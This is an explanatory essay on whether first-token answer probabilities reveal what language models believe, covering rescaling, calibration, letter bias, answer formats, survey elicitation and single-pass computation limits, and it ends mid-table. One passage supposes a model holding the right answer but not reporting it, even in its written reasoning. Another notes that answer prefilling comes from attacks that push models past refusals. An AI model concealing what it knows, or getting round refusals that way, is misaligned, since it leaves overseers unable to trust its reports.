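# Do first-token answer probabilities reveal what a language model believes?

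## What first-token probabilities are and what would count as a belief

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next, where a token is a word or part of a word. To produce a reply, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Researchers can ask a question with lettered options and, before the model has written anything, check the probability it gives each letter as the first token. They treat these probabilities as the model's answer and its confidence. Survey researchers use this method to measure a model's opinions, and exam graders have used it too. According to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), the original scoring code for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, used token probabilities,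 and Stanford's own test suite moved away from them because many companies do not share the probabilities with outsiders.

Whether the split shows what the model *believes* is a further question, and it depends on what the number measures.

### From a prompt to four numbers

Take this prompt:

> What is the capital of Australia?
> A. Sydney
> B. Melbourne
> C. Canberra
> D. Perth
> Answer:

The model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. From the last layer's list at the final position (the colon) it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. "Banana" gets a score too. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, write it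 as

p_k = e^(x_k / T) / Σ_i e^(x_i / T)

where x_k is the logit of token k, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that the user picks. Exponentiating makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the terms sum to one.

In an invented example, C has a logit of 4, A has 3, B has 1 and D has 0. "The" (as in "The capital is...") also has 3, and all other tokens are negligible. At T = 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 20.1, 2.7, 1.0 and 20.1, which total 98.5, so C gets 55%, A 20%, B 3%, D 1% and "The" 20%. Software usually returns these values as logprobs, the natural logarithms of the probabilities, and C's is about −0.59. At T = 2, the same logits would give C only 39%. Because the temperature is not part of the model, any comparison needs a fixed value. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary choice is the one used in training, typically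 1.

An evaluator who wants an answer from A to D now drops "The" and rescales the rest to sum to one, which gives C 70%, A 26%, B 3% and D 1%. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) applies this method to models' answers to survey questions. It requests the logprobs of the 20 most likely first tokens, keeps those that are option letters, exponentiates and normalises. A letter missing from the 20 receives an equal share of the leftover probability, capped at the smallest value among the letters that did appear. If no usable letter appears, every option gets the same probability. That last rule is somewhat worrying, because a model that was about to write something else entirely then appears to have perfectly balanced opinions.

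The 55% and the 70% are both first-token probabilities, but 55% is the chance that the reply opens with C, and 70% is the chance that it opens with C *given* that it opens with one of the four letters. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) uses whole statements instead of letters. It computes the probability of each statement, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and the same sentence with Iran, and applies softmax to those. Relabelling or rewording a question can change any of these figures.

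### Answering now, answering after reasoning, and reading the activations

Write the first-token probability as p(a | q, answer now): the probability of answer a to question q when the model must answer at once. Current models can usually write out some reasoning first. Call one such piece of reasoning a path, z. The model could write a huge number of different paths, some likelier than others, and each leaves it with its own probabilities for the final answer. Averaging over all of them gives the path-averaged probability:

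P(a | q) = Σ_z p(z | q) · p(a | q, z)

Suppose in 80% of cases the model writes that Australia's capital was purpose-built, and then gives C a probability of 99%. In the other 20%, it writes about the size of Sydney and gives C a probability of 5%. The path-averaged probability of C is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 80%, compared with 70% for the immediate answer.

The probability of an immediate answer can differ from the overall probability, which averages over all paths. The immediate answer covers only the case in which the path is empty, and nothing in the formula ties that case to the others. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the same sum over paths as a training objective in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, and explicitly separate it from what they call the non-thinking probability. They also note that there are too many paths to compute the sum exactly. The usual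 shortcut, introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), is to sample several paths and take the most common answer.

The path average also differs from the probability of any one complete reply. The most likely single transcript might end in "Sydney" even though most of the probability is spread over thousands of less likely transcripts that end in "Canberra". *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) gives this as the reason to measure uncertainty over answers rather than over whole outputs. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines the average from any point in a partly written path, not only from the bare question, which gives a sequence of answer probabilities that change as the reasoning proceeds.

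A researcher with access to the model's internals can instead read the activations, the numbers that the layers compute on the way from prompt to logits. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to decode something from those numbers, such as whether a statement is true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. The probe doesn't receive the prompt. Its output can look just like the other two quantities (70% for Canberra, say), but it depends on the examples researchers chose to train the probe as well as on the model.

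### Calibration and ranking

Each of these quantities can serve as a confidence score, and a confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if the answers it gives 70% are right 70% of the time. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. In the notation of *CALIBER* (2026), with n answers in bins B_m,

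ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

The other measure, AUROC, depends only on how answers rank by confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

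In this made-up case, six of ten answers are right: four of the five in group X and two of the five in group Y. The rows show four ways of assigning confidence to the same ten answers.

| Confidence in group X | Confidence in group Y | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the top row, group X is right 80% of the time at 90% confidence and group Y is right 40% of the time at 60% confidence, so the gaps are 0.10 and 0.20 and the ECE, their average, is 0.15. For AUROC, there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2. Counting ties as half gives 17/24, or 0.71. Raising every confidence towards certainty (second row) more than doubles the ECE but doesn't change the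 AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order.

The pattern in the second row is common in real models. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found high ECE even though the models separated right answers from wrong ones well, and traced the miscalibration to overly sharp distributions. This is the less serious problem, since rescaling can fix it, as in the third row. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that adjusting a single temperature after training was surprisingly effective.

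The bottom row is worse, and ECE alone would hide it. Giving every answer the average accuracy is perfectly calibrated and useless for telling which answers are wrong. Something milder shows up in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), which compared verbal, behavioural and internal confidence. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to tell apart. Yet the behavioural signal, based on consensus, had more than twice the *resolution* of the verbal one, meaning that accuracy varied much more between its high-confidence and low-confidence answers. (The pooled ECEs do come from different sets of questions for each signal, so the near-tie is a little less neat than it looks.)

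ECE also depends on the rescaling step. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) computed it from both raw and rescaled first-token probabilities for 125 combinations of small model, dataset and prompt. The two versions differed by 0.149 on average. The largest difference was for Mistral-7B-Instruct on a sentiment test, where ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with rescaled ones. The same model can therefore look very badly or very well calibrated on the same questions, depending on a step that many papers don't mention.

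Both measures require answers that can be marked right or wrong, which opinion questions don't have. Most evidence on whether token probabilities are reliable therefore comes from factual questions, and applying it to opinions requires an extra assumption.

### Why the probability of a word is not yet a degree of belief

What a token probability measures depends on how developers trained the model. In the first stage, pre-training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network to give more probability to the token that came next in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model's probabilities estimate how often people would write each continuation. Developers then train it further on instructions with good responses, and usually also with rewards for responses that people or automatic checks prefer. This produces a post-trained model, the kind the public uses.

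In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue that neither kind of training teaches a model to match its token probabilities to the chances of events in the world. Their example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time. A base model completing "The coin landed on" should reproduce how often writers put "heads" there, which depends on their habits as well as on coins. A post-trained model asked to predict the toss should give "heads" a probability of 100%, since always saying "heads" maximises its accuracy. The right answer is 60% only when the model is asked to *state the chance*. The three numbers can differ even when the information about the coin is the same. Base models' probabilities are also skewed because people tend not to write down the obvious. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because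 hardly anyone mentions that a banana is yellow.

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tested models on texts in which the chances can be calculated from the numbers given, for instance 98 in 197 for "red" and 99 in 197 for "blue". The models' token probabilities did not match the chances. On Wagner and Abend's account, this mismatch is unsurprising for a post-trained model, because a responder that must name one colour should always name blue, even though its chance is only 50.3%.

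On the other side, *Are language models rational?* (2024) proposes asking "Is it the case that p?" and defining the model's credence (its degree of belief) in p as the probability of assenting divided by the probability of assenting or dissenting. This is the same rescaling step as before, with yes and no in place of letters. The paper grants that a base model may have no beliefs, since it is trained to match text, not to be truthful, and bases its case mainly on models whose further training rewards truthfulness. The disagreement is then about how such training affects this number. If it only makes the model more likely to output its best guess, then when that guess is "yes", the probability of "yes" will be higher than any degree of belief behind it. Keeling and Street add that credences attach to propositions and probabilities to tokens, and that no simple rule converts one into the other.

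### A working standard for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose a test for belief that doesn't first require settling whether models have minds. It has four requirements, which a representation inside a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the readout is mostly right on questions where the model ought to be right, such as settled facts that its training text covers well. Accuracy alone is weak evidence, because many other properties, such as "most Westerners accept this", coincide with truth on any usable test set. *Coherence* means that the readout is logically consistent and stays stable under paraphrase. For example, high confidence that Paris is in France should go with low confidence that it is not. *Uniformity* means that the same decoding method works for cities, arithmetic and job applicants alike. Without it, nobody can trust the readout on questions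 whose answers they don't already have. *Use* means that the model uses the representation to produce its output. Researchers can test this by intervening, for example by pushing the activations for a true statement in the "false" direction and checking whether the model's answers change to match.

Herrmann and Levinstein wrote these requirements for internal representations because they doubt that outputs are enough. A person who bets money on a claim reveals something about how strongly they believe it, but a model can't collect winnings. The requirements are still reasonable tests for first-token probabilities. A simple test of coherence is whether the probabilities of "yes" to a claim and "yes" to its negation sum to about one. In one sense, a first-token probability trivially meets the use requirement, since it determines which token comes out. The more important test of use is whether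 the same leaning also guides the model when it reasons at length, gives advice or takes actions, and the probability alone is no evidence of that.

### What a wrong immediate answer may mean

Suppose the model had put 70% on Sydney. It may *lack the information*, because nothing in its weights (the numbers set by training) or in the prompt determines the answer. It may *not have computed the answer yet*. Few people have memorized the product of 17 and 24, but many can work it out if they have a moment, and a model that must answer with its next token doesn't have that extra time. Or it may have the answer available but *not report* it, perhaps because a popular misconception is the more likely text or because training rewarded a different reply.

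For factual questions, the first explanation is less common than one might think. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the source text up to the answer and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact, without reasoning. To count as *knowing* the fact, the model also had to answer four separate questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band first played at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall without it.

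A correct answer after reasoning doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact, since it can also infer the answer or make an educated guess. Calderon and colleagues keep a separate category for such cases. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) provides a partial cross-check by giving the model a first-token cue. The cue recovered about 60% of the failures that reasoning could also repair and 27–34% of the rest. Reasoning and the cue therefore tend to recover the same facts, which is consistent with the model having stored them. The 27–34% is harder to interpret because a cue makes guessing easier, but the model may also have stored some of those facts without being able to reach them by reasoning.

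Neither experiment isolates the case in which a model already has the correct answer but gives a different one. In the output, this case looks the same as the other two, with a low probability on the correct letter. More reasoning may not reveal the answer, because whatever keeps it out of the first token can also keep it out of the written reasoning. The path-averaged probability would then also be too low, and reading the model's activations would be more promising.

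## How the answer format changes the first token

A model that would answer correctly in its own words can still give the right letter a low probability. A first-token probability covers only one position in the text, and the model may be about to write something else there, such as "Sure" or "The". It may also favor a particular letter for reasons unrelated to the question.

### When the options hold 4% between them

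Suppose a chat model that tends to open politely gets the question about Australia's capital, and its first-token probabilities are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| First token | Probability | After rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Sure", "The" or "I" | 96% | dropped |
| A (Sydney) | 2.4% | 60% |
| B (Melbourne) | 0.4% | 10% |
| C (Canberra) | 1.0% | 25% |
| D (Perth) | 0.2% | 5% |

The evaluator records 60% confidence in Sydney, but that figure describes only the one reply in 25 that opens with a letter. Suppose that 90% of the other replies, which open with "Sure", "The" or "I", go on to name Canberra. The chance that a reply names Canberra is then 0.96 × 0.9 + 0.01, or about 87%. Even a reply that opens with "A" may not be choosing an option, because "A" is also an English word and the reply might continue "A common mistake is to say Sydney".

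Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, give a condition under which the missing probability can't change which option comes out on top:

1 − Σ P(option) < P(top option) − P(runner-up)

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has 55% and "puddle" has 35%, so "puddle" would still be behind even if it gained all of the missing 10%. They were considering synonyms of the options, but the same arithmetic applies to whole replies. In the Canberra example, 96% is missing and the gap is 1.4 points, so the top answer could easily change.

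*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) defends the rescaled numbers, arguing that the relative probabilities of the letters are meaningful in any model that follows instructions reasonably well, even if its reply would have opened with filler. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for this. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely first token was a valid letter only 2.4% of the time, but the most likely letter was correct for 97.1% of the questions.

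Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found a case where the defence fails. Their prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked whether 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 out of 100 readers would get it right. Qwen3 models answered the quoted question first. On Qwen3-4B, the total probability of the five permitted numbers was typically about 10⁻¹⁵. Rescaling still produced a forecast, but its average AUROC across three Qwen3 models was 0.49, no better than chance.

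In the same paper, Guo and colleagues tested a common confidence score based on asking a model whether its own answer is true. "True" and "False" again held almost none of the probability, typically under one part in ten million. This time the rescaled score worked, with an AUROC of 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on trivia questions. A tiny share for the options is therefore a warning that the rescaled score may fail, and testing it on questions with known answers shows whether it does.

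### Favoured letters and competing words

Even when nearly all the probability is on the answer options, how it is split between them can depend on their labels. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models for this selection bias. Llama-30B's accuracy on MMLU was originally 53.1%. It rose to 68.2% when they moved every right answer to A, and fell to 41.2% when they moved every right answer to D. GPT-3.5-turbo did best when the right answer was always C.

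A model might favour an option because of its letter or its place in the list. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that B could label any place, and in another test removed them. They measured the bias by how much accuracy varied with the letter of the right answer, as a standard deviation in percentage points. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, this spread was 5.5 in the original format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so most of the bias came from the letters. Some other models, including Llama-30B, still had a clear position bias. Telling GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order didn't help, and having it reason first reduced the spread only to 4.5.

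High accuracy can hide a model's bias toward particular answer letters. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites tests of four commercial models in which position bias was detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. This would make sense if letter bias mostly changes the answer when the options are otherwise about equally probable. If so, a model with a near-perfect exam score could still have a strong letter bias on harder questions or matters of opinion.

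Wording causes a different problem when researchers score the answers themselves instead of letters. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The listed answer was "whirlpool bath", but a language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", an unlisted near-synonym. That probability is unavailable to "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can score higher even if the model strongly favours baths. Similarly, GPT-3 scored "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but scored "Canada" above "U.S. of A.".

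This problem also affects letter answers, to a smaller degree, because "A" and "a" are different tokens. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* reports many cases in which B was the most likely single token, but A became the most likely answer once the evaluators combined equivalent tokens.

### The two studies that compared letters with written answers

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the most likely first-token letter differs from the answer the model writes. They tested six post-trained models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on MMLU and on 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions. The models answered each opinion question ten times with the options in different orders. A classifier trained on hand-labelled replies then labelled each written reply with the option it gave, or as a refusal.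 It was right on 99% of test replies, compared with 55% for simple text matching.

On the opinion questions, the first-token letter and the written answer disagreed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for the 70B version. On MMLU, the figures were 51.4% and 13.2%, and the Mistral family ranged from 9% to 15%. Telling the models to start with a single letter usually reduced the disagreement but didn't remove it. Refusals explained a good part of the disagreement, as Llama 2 7B refused about half of the opinion questions.

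When the prompt included a sample question with placeholder options and the answer "C", Llama 2 70B's most likely letter was C about 85% of the time, up from 32% under the strict instruction without the sample. Its written answers were much more evenly spread, so an evaluator reading only the letters would have mistaken an effect of the prompt for consistent views.

The follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), tested which kind of answer is more stable. The last two columns show the entropy of the answers when the options are reordered. The entropy is 0 if the model always picks the same answer and 2 if it picks each of four answers equally often.

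| Model | Letter and text disagree | MMLU accuracy, letter | MMLU accuracy, text | Entropy, letter | Entropy, text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

It hardly matters whether a researcher uses the first-token answer or the written answer if the two rarely disagree, but when they often disagree, the written answer is more accurate and more stable. Some of that stability comes from refusals, however. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 MMLU questions on moral scenarios, so its written answers in that subject were perfectly consistent but scored zero.

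### Newer models

The problem persists in newer models, at least those with public weights, although they follow instructions better than these older ones. Cappelletti and colleagues found that the most likely first token on MMLU was a valid letter 85.9% of the time for Qwen-2-7B, but only 10.7% for Phi-4 and 9.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. (These figures aren't mismatch rates in Wang's sense, since the most likely letter could still agree with the text.) In Guo and colleagues' forecasting test, all nine models, including the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, gave the permitted numbers less than half the probability on a typical question.

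Post-training can also lead a model to put nearly all the probability on one first token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the post-trained Gemma 4 31B gave 99.5% of the probability to a single opening token on school maths problems. Forcing it to start with a less likely token hardly changed how often it solved them. The 99.5% therefore reflects the model's confidence about how to begin and provides almost no information about the answer.

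The largest commercial models are harder to check. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, could get the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o but no probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 or o3-mini.

### What the repairs recover

Averaging over option orders deals with favoured letters and positions. The evaluator asks the question once per order, each time notes the probability of whichever letter now labels a given answer o, and takes the mean:

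P̃(o) = (1/N) Σ P(letter of o in order k | q, order k)

where the sum runs over N orders. If Canberra gets 80% as A, 60% as B, 70% as C and 50% as D, its average is 65%. Four options have 24 possible orders, but rotating the list needs only four and still puts each answer under each letter once. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) cites a result for two tasks with 20 options: averaging over rotations, together with a correction for favoured labels, cut the share of changed answers from 0.33 to 0.14 and 0.18. That took 20 runs per question. If a company doesn't share probabilities, researchers can still take a majority vote over the rotations, as in *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026).

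A bias score can fall without the answers becoming steadier. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) expresses the score as the share of questions on which the answer flips, multiplied by how unevenly the model chooses letters on those questions. A repair could therefore halve the score by evening out the letters while just as many answers flip.

Zheng and colleagues' PriDe method needs less computation. It estimates the letter bias from a small sample of questions, perhaps 5%, and divides it out of the rest. They call what is left the model's "true belief" about the option, which assumes that the observed probability is a letter bias multiplied by a belief that doesn't depend on the order of the options. Correcting the split between letters doesn't help much if the reply was going to start with something else. In *Look at the Text*, written answers had less selection bias than PriDe's corrected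 letters for the two models whose letters and text disagreed more than half the time.

Evaluators can avoid letters by scoring the whole answer. They multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and often average the logarithms so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. But different wordings of the same answer then split its probability again. Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:", so that rare wordings aren't penalised. For the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier questions of another science test.

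Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the correction mainly helps when the prompt doesn't list the options. Listing them puts most of the probability on the listed wordings, but raised accuracy for only some models. The best-performing post-trained models needed the list and generally did worse with the correction. Two of the base models did better without the list, even though the options then received less probability. A method that improves accuracy for a base model can therefore reduce it for the post-trained version.

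The easiest way to get an answer letter as the first token is to start the reply for the model. Cappelletti and colleagues began the reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the next token. This gives a forced answer. Researchers can also insert such a phrase to interrupt reasoning that has already begun. The share of MMLU questions on which Llama-3.1-8B's most likely token was a valid letter rose from 9.5% to 99.3%. Average accuracy over 14 tests rose for all eight models, by between 1.8 points for Ministral-8B and 25.9 points for Gemma-2-9B. Calibration mostly improved too. Asking for a letter in the prompt was less reliable and lowered accuracy for some models.

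Starting the reply with an answer phrase doesn't always work. Phi-4's most likely token was still a valid letter on only 41.2% of MMLU questions. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), which asked models to pick a number, Mistral-7B-Instruct assigned valid answers a total probability of less than 0.01%, even with the start of the reply filled in. In Guo and colleagues' test, the phrase "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the forecasts' AUROC from 0.49 to 0.62, but as probabilities they were still slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

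One widely used scoring prompt ended without a space, so they also tried adding a space to the start of each of its five options. The options' share on Qwen3-4B rose from about 0.001% to 99.4%, but the repair failed because all five options now began with the same token, the space, and the first token could no longer distinguish them.

The last fix is to let the model write its reply and then classify the text, as Wang and colleagues did. This works even when the reply starts with an opener or is a refusal, but it requires a full reply and a good classifier. Researchers who sample several replies can also group them by meaning. Cappelletti and colleagues found that reading the first token after an answer phrase was often as accurate on exam questions as classifying the full reply, with much less computation.

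### Surveys, where no right answer exposes the error

A bad answer format usually lowers a model's score on an exam. Survey questions have no correct answers to score against, so the same problem is harder to notice, because any set of percentages could plausibly be somebody's opinion.

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which covers facts such as income, education and health insurance, and read the first-token probabilities in the standard way. All the models had a substantial bias involving the letter A, especially the smaller ones. After they averaged over option orders, the base models' answers were almost exactly uniform, regardless of the question or the model's size. Post-trained models' answers varied more but were not consistently closer to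 the census. Even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to a uniform split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model that spreads its answers evenly will look most similar to whichever group has the most evenly divided opinions. Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that base models were closest to lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these were the groups whose answers in the surveys were closest to uniform. The resemblance may therefore have nothing to do with what the models learned about these groups.

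Averaging over option orders can also mislead. A model that ignores the question and always picks A will give every option the same average probability, just as a truly undecided model would. The answers for each separate order can distinguish the two cases, so researchers should report those as well.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten newer models, using 32 million simulated responses. Each prompt described a person, and the model had to predict that person's political answers. For the largest models, the study measured how well the answers agreed when the options were reversed or their text was replaced with letters, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. First-token probabilities scored 0.27, and adding an answer phrase raised this only to 0.32. Classifying free-text answers scored 0.76,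 and allowing only tokens that can produce a valid option in a fixed format scored 0.74.

The blocking method adds no extra reasoning, so on surveys a better format alone can account for most of the improvement. The method also predicted people's votes much better than first-token probabilities did. But the model was predicting what a described person had told a pollster, and it can do that well without revealing its own views, if it has any.

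### Is the written answer any closer to a belief?

One could object that written text is also only behaviour. If the model puts most of its first-token probability on C and then writes "A", the mismatch doesn't show which of the two is the model's belief.

I think the objection is right, but it doesn't make letters and written answers equally good evidence of belief. The written answers were more accurate on MMLU and more stable when the options were reordered. Accuracy and stability under rewording are both among Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements for belief, so where letters and text diverge widely, the letters are the weaker candidate. On opinion questions, stability is the only evidence left, and a model can be stable because training gave it a stock reply. Refusals are the clearest case, since they show what the model will say to a user but not which option it would have picked.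 An answer phrase doesn't settle that either. Cappelletti and colleagues took the technique from attacks that get models past their refusals, so it produces an answer partly by keeping the model from declining.

Written answers can also leave out information that the probabilities contain. When Guo and colleagues let the models write their forecasts freely, Qwen3-14B wrote "70" for 232 of 240 passages. Across four models, the written forecasts separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities after an answer phrase did, with an AUROC 0.08 lower. The text contains only the number the model chose, so if that number is always 70, only the probabilities vary between passages.

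Not every mismatch is a formatting error. One of the Llama 2 replies in *Look at the Text* opens with "Sure!" and states the least common multiple of two numbers before it gives a letter. When the model produces the letter, it can use everything it has already written, which it could not do at the first token.

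## What a model can work out before its first word

To start that reply with the letter, Llama 2 would first have to find the least common multiple and match it to an option, and a model can do only a limited amount of computation before its first word.

### One pass through the layers

A model runs its layers in a fixed order, once for each new token. Each layer uses the output of the layer below it, so a step that needs another step's result has to happen in a higher layer. A longer prompt gives the model more positions to process in parallel, but no more layers. Written reasoning allows more sequential steps, because the model feeds each token back into the bottom layer, and that token can carry a result from the top layer. If a model has L layers and writes T tokens before its answer, the longest chain of dependent layer computations grows from L to L × (T + 1). With 80 layers and 100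 tokens of reasoning, the chain grows from 80 to 8,080.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what this adds for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens the model may write before it answers. Their main positive result is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

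If a Turing machine (the standard idealised computer) can decide a question about an input of length n in t(n) steps, then some transformer can decide it by writing t(n) tokens. Earlier proofs show that transformers that write no tokens can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of fixed depth and manageable size. Such circuits can count and add, but complexity theorists think the circuits can't simulate every finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and updates its state after each. Transformers can do this if they write a number of tokens proportional to n. With a polynomial number of tokens, such as n², they can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. If the number of tokens grows only like log n, the gain is small, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify a concrete problem where it would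 help.

The upper limits assume that the model's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The claim about finite-state machines depends on an unproven conjecture, that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹. The positive results need a slightly idealised transformer, in which each attention head gives equal weight to all the tokens it picks out. These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The limits concern ever longer inputs, so they don't predict how many steps a particular 80-layer model can manage.

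He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured this in small transformers that had to combine a list of rotations into one of 60 possible results. Models trained to answer at once could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. Four-layer models that wrote down the running result after each rotation solved lists of 128. When He and colleagues replaced the running results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%).

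The proofs set an upper limit on what a model can do in one pass, but what ordinary language models have learned to do can be far below it. Qwen3-32B solved 62% of problems with four rotations when it could reason in full, and at most 3% when it couldn't. Lack of depth is unlikely to be the reason, since a four-layer network trained for the task could follow 30 rotations. Qwen3 models also did just as badly on variants that a fixed-depth circuit can solve.

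### Two questions about yttrium

These questions have the same answer:

> Which element has atomic number 39?
>
> Which element's atomic number is Mozart's age at death plus the number of strings on a violin?

The short question needs one association, between 39 and yttrium. If the model has stored it and can reach it, writing a paragraph first changes nothing, and the probability of "yttrium" as the first token is a fair measure of what the model knows. (Even simple recall isn't always this safe, since Calderon and colleagues found stored facts that models could reach only by reasoning.)

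Some steps in the long question have to be done in order. The model can look up Mozart's age (35) and the number of strings (4) at the same time, but it needs both before it can add them, and it needs the sum before it can look up element 39. If it gets no further than Mozart's age, the most likely first token might be "bromine", which is element 35. Suppose bromine gets 30% and yttrium, element 39, gets 10%. The same model might give yttrium 99% once it has written "35 + 4 = 39", so the 10% mostly shows how far the calculation had got, and we can't conclude from bromine's 30% that the model thinks the answer is bromine.

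Even with enough layers, a model may fail because the facts are in the wrong ones. If the layers that link 39 to yttrium come before those that produce the sum, the model computes the sum too late to use it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites an experiment that fits this explanation, in which copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one fixed up to 66% of wrong answers to two-step questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models reliably combined two facts when the second step stayed within what their training data covered, but otherwise failed, even though they had learned both facts.

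### What current models manage without writing

A model's immediate answers can miss much of what it can work out by reasoning, and so can hide differences between models. In an early example from 2022, Suzgun and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models on some of the hardest tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. On a puzzle about who is lying, immediate answers were right about 50% of the time at every model size, which is no better than guessing. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, accuracy rose with size to nearly 100%.

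Newer models can do more in one pass. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) tested models on questions made of successive lookups, called hops, each of which needs the previous answer. One example is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year found by adding the atomic number of rubidium to 1900. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions right. The table shows two later models, with and without filler (here, counting from 1 to 300 before the answer).

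| Model | 2 hops | 2 hops, filler | 3 hops | 3 hops, filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

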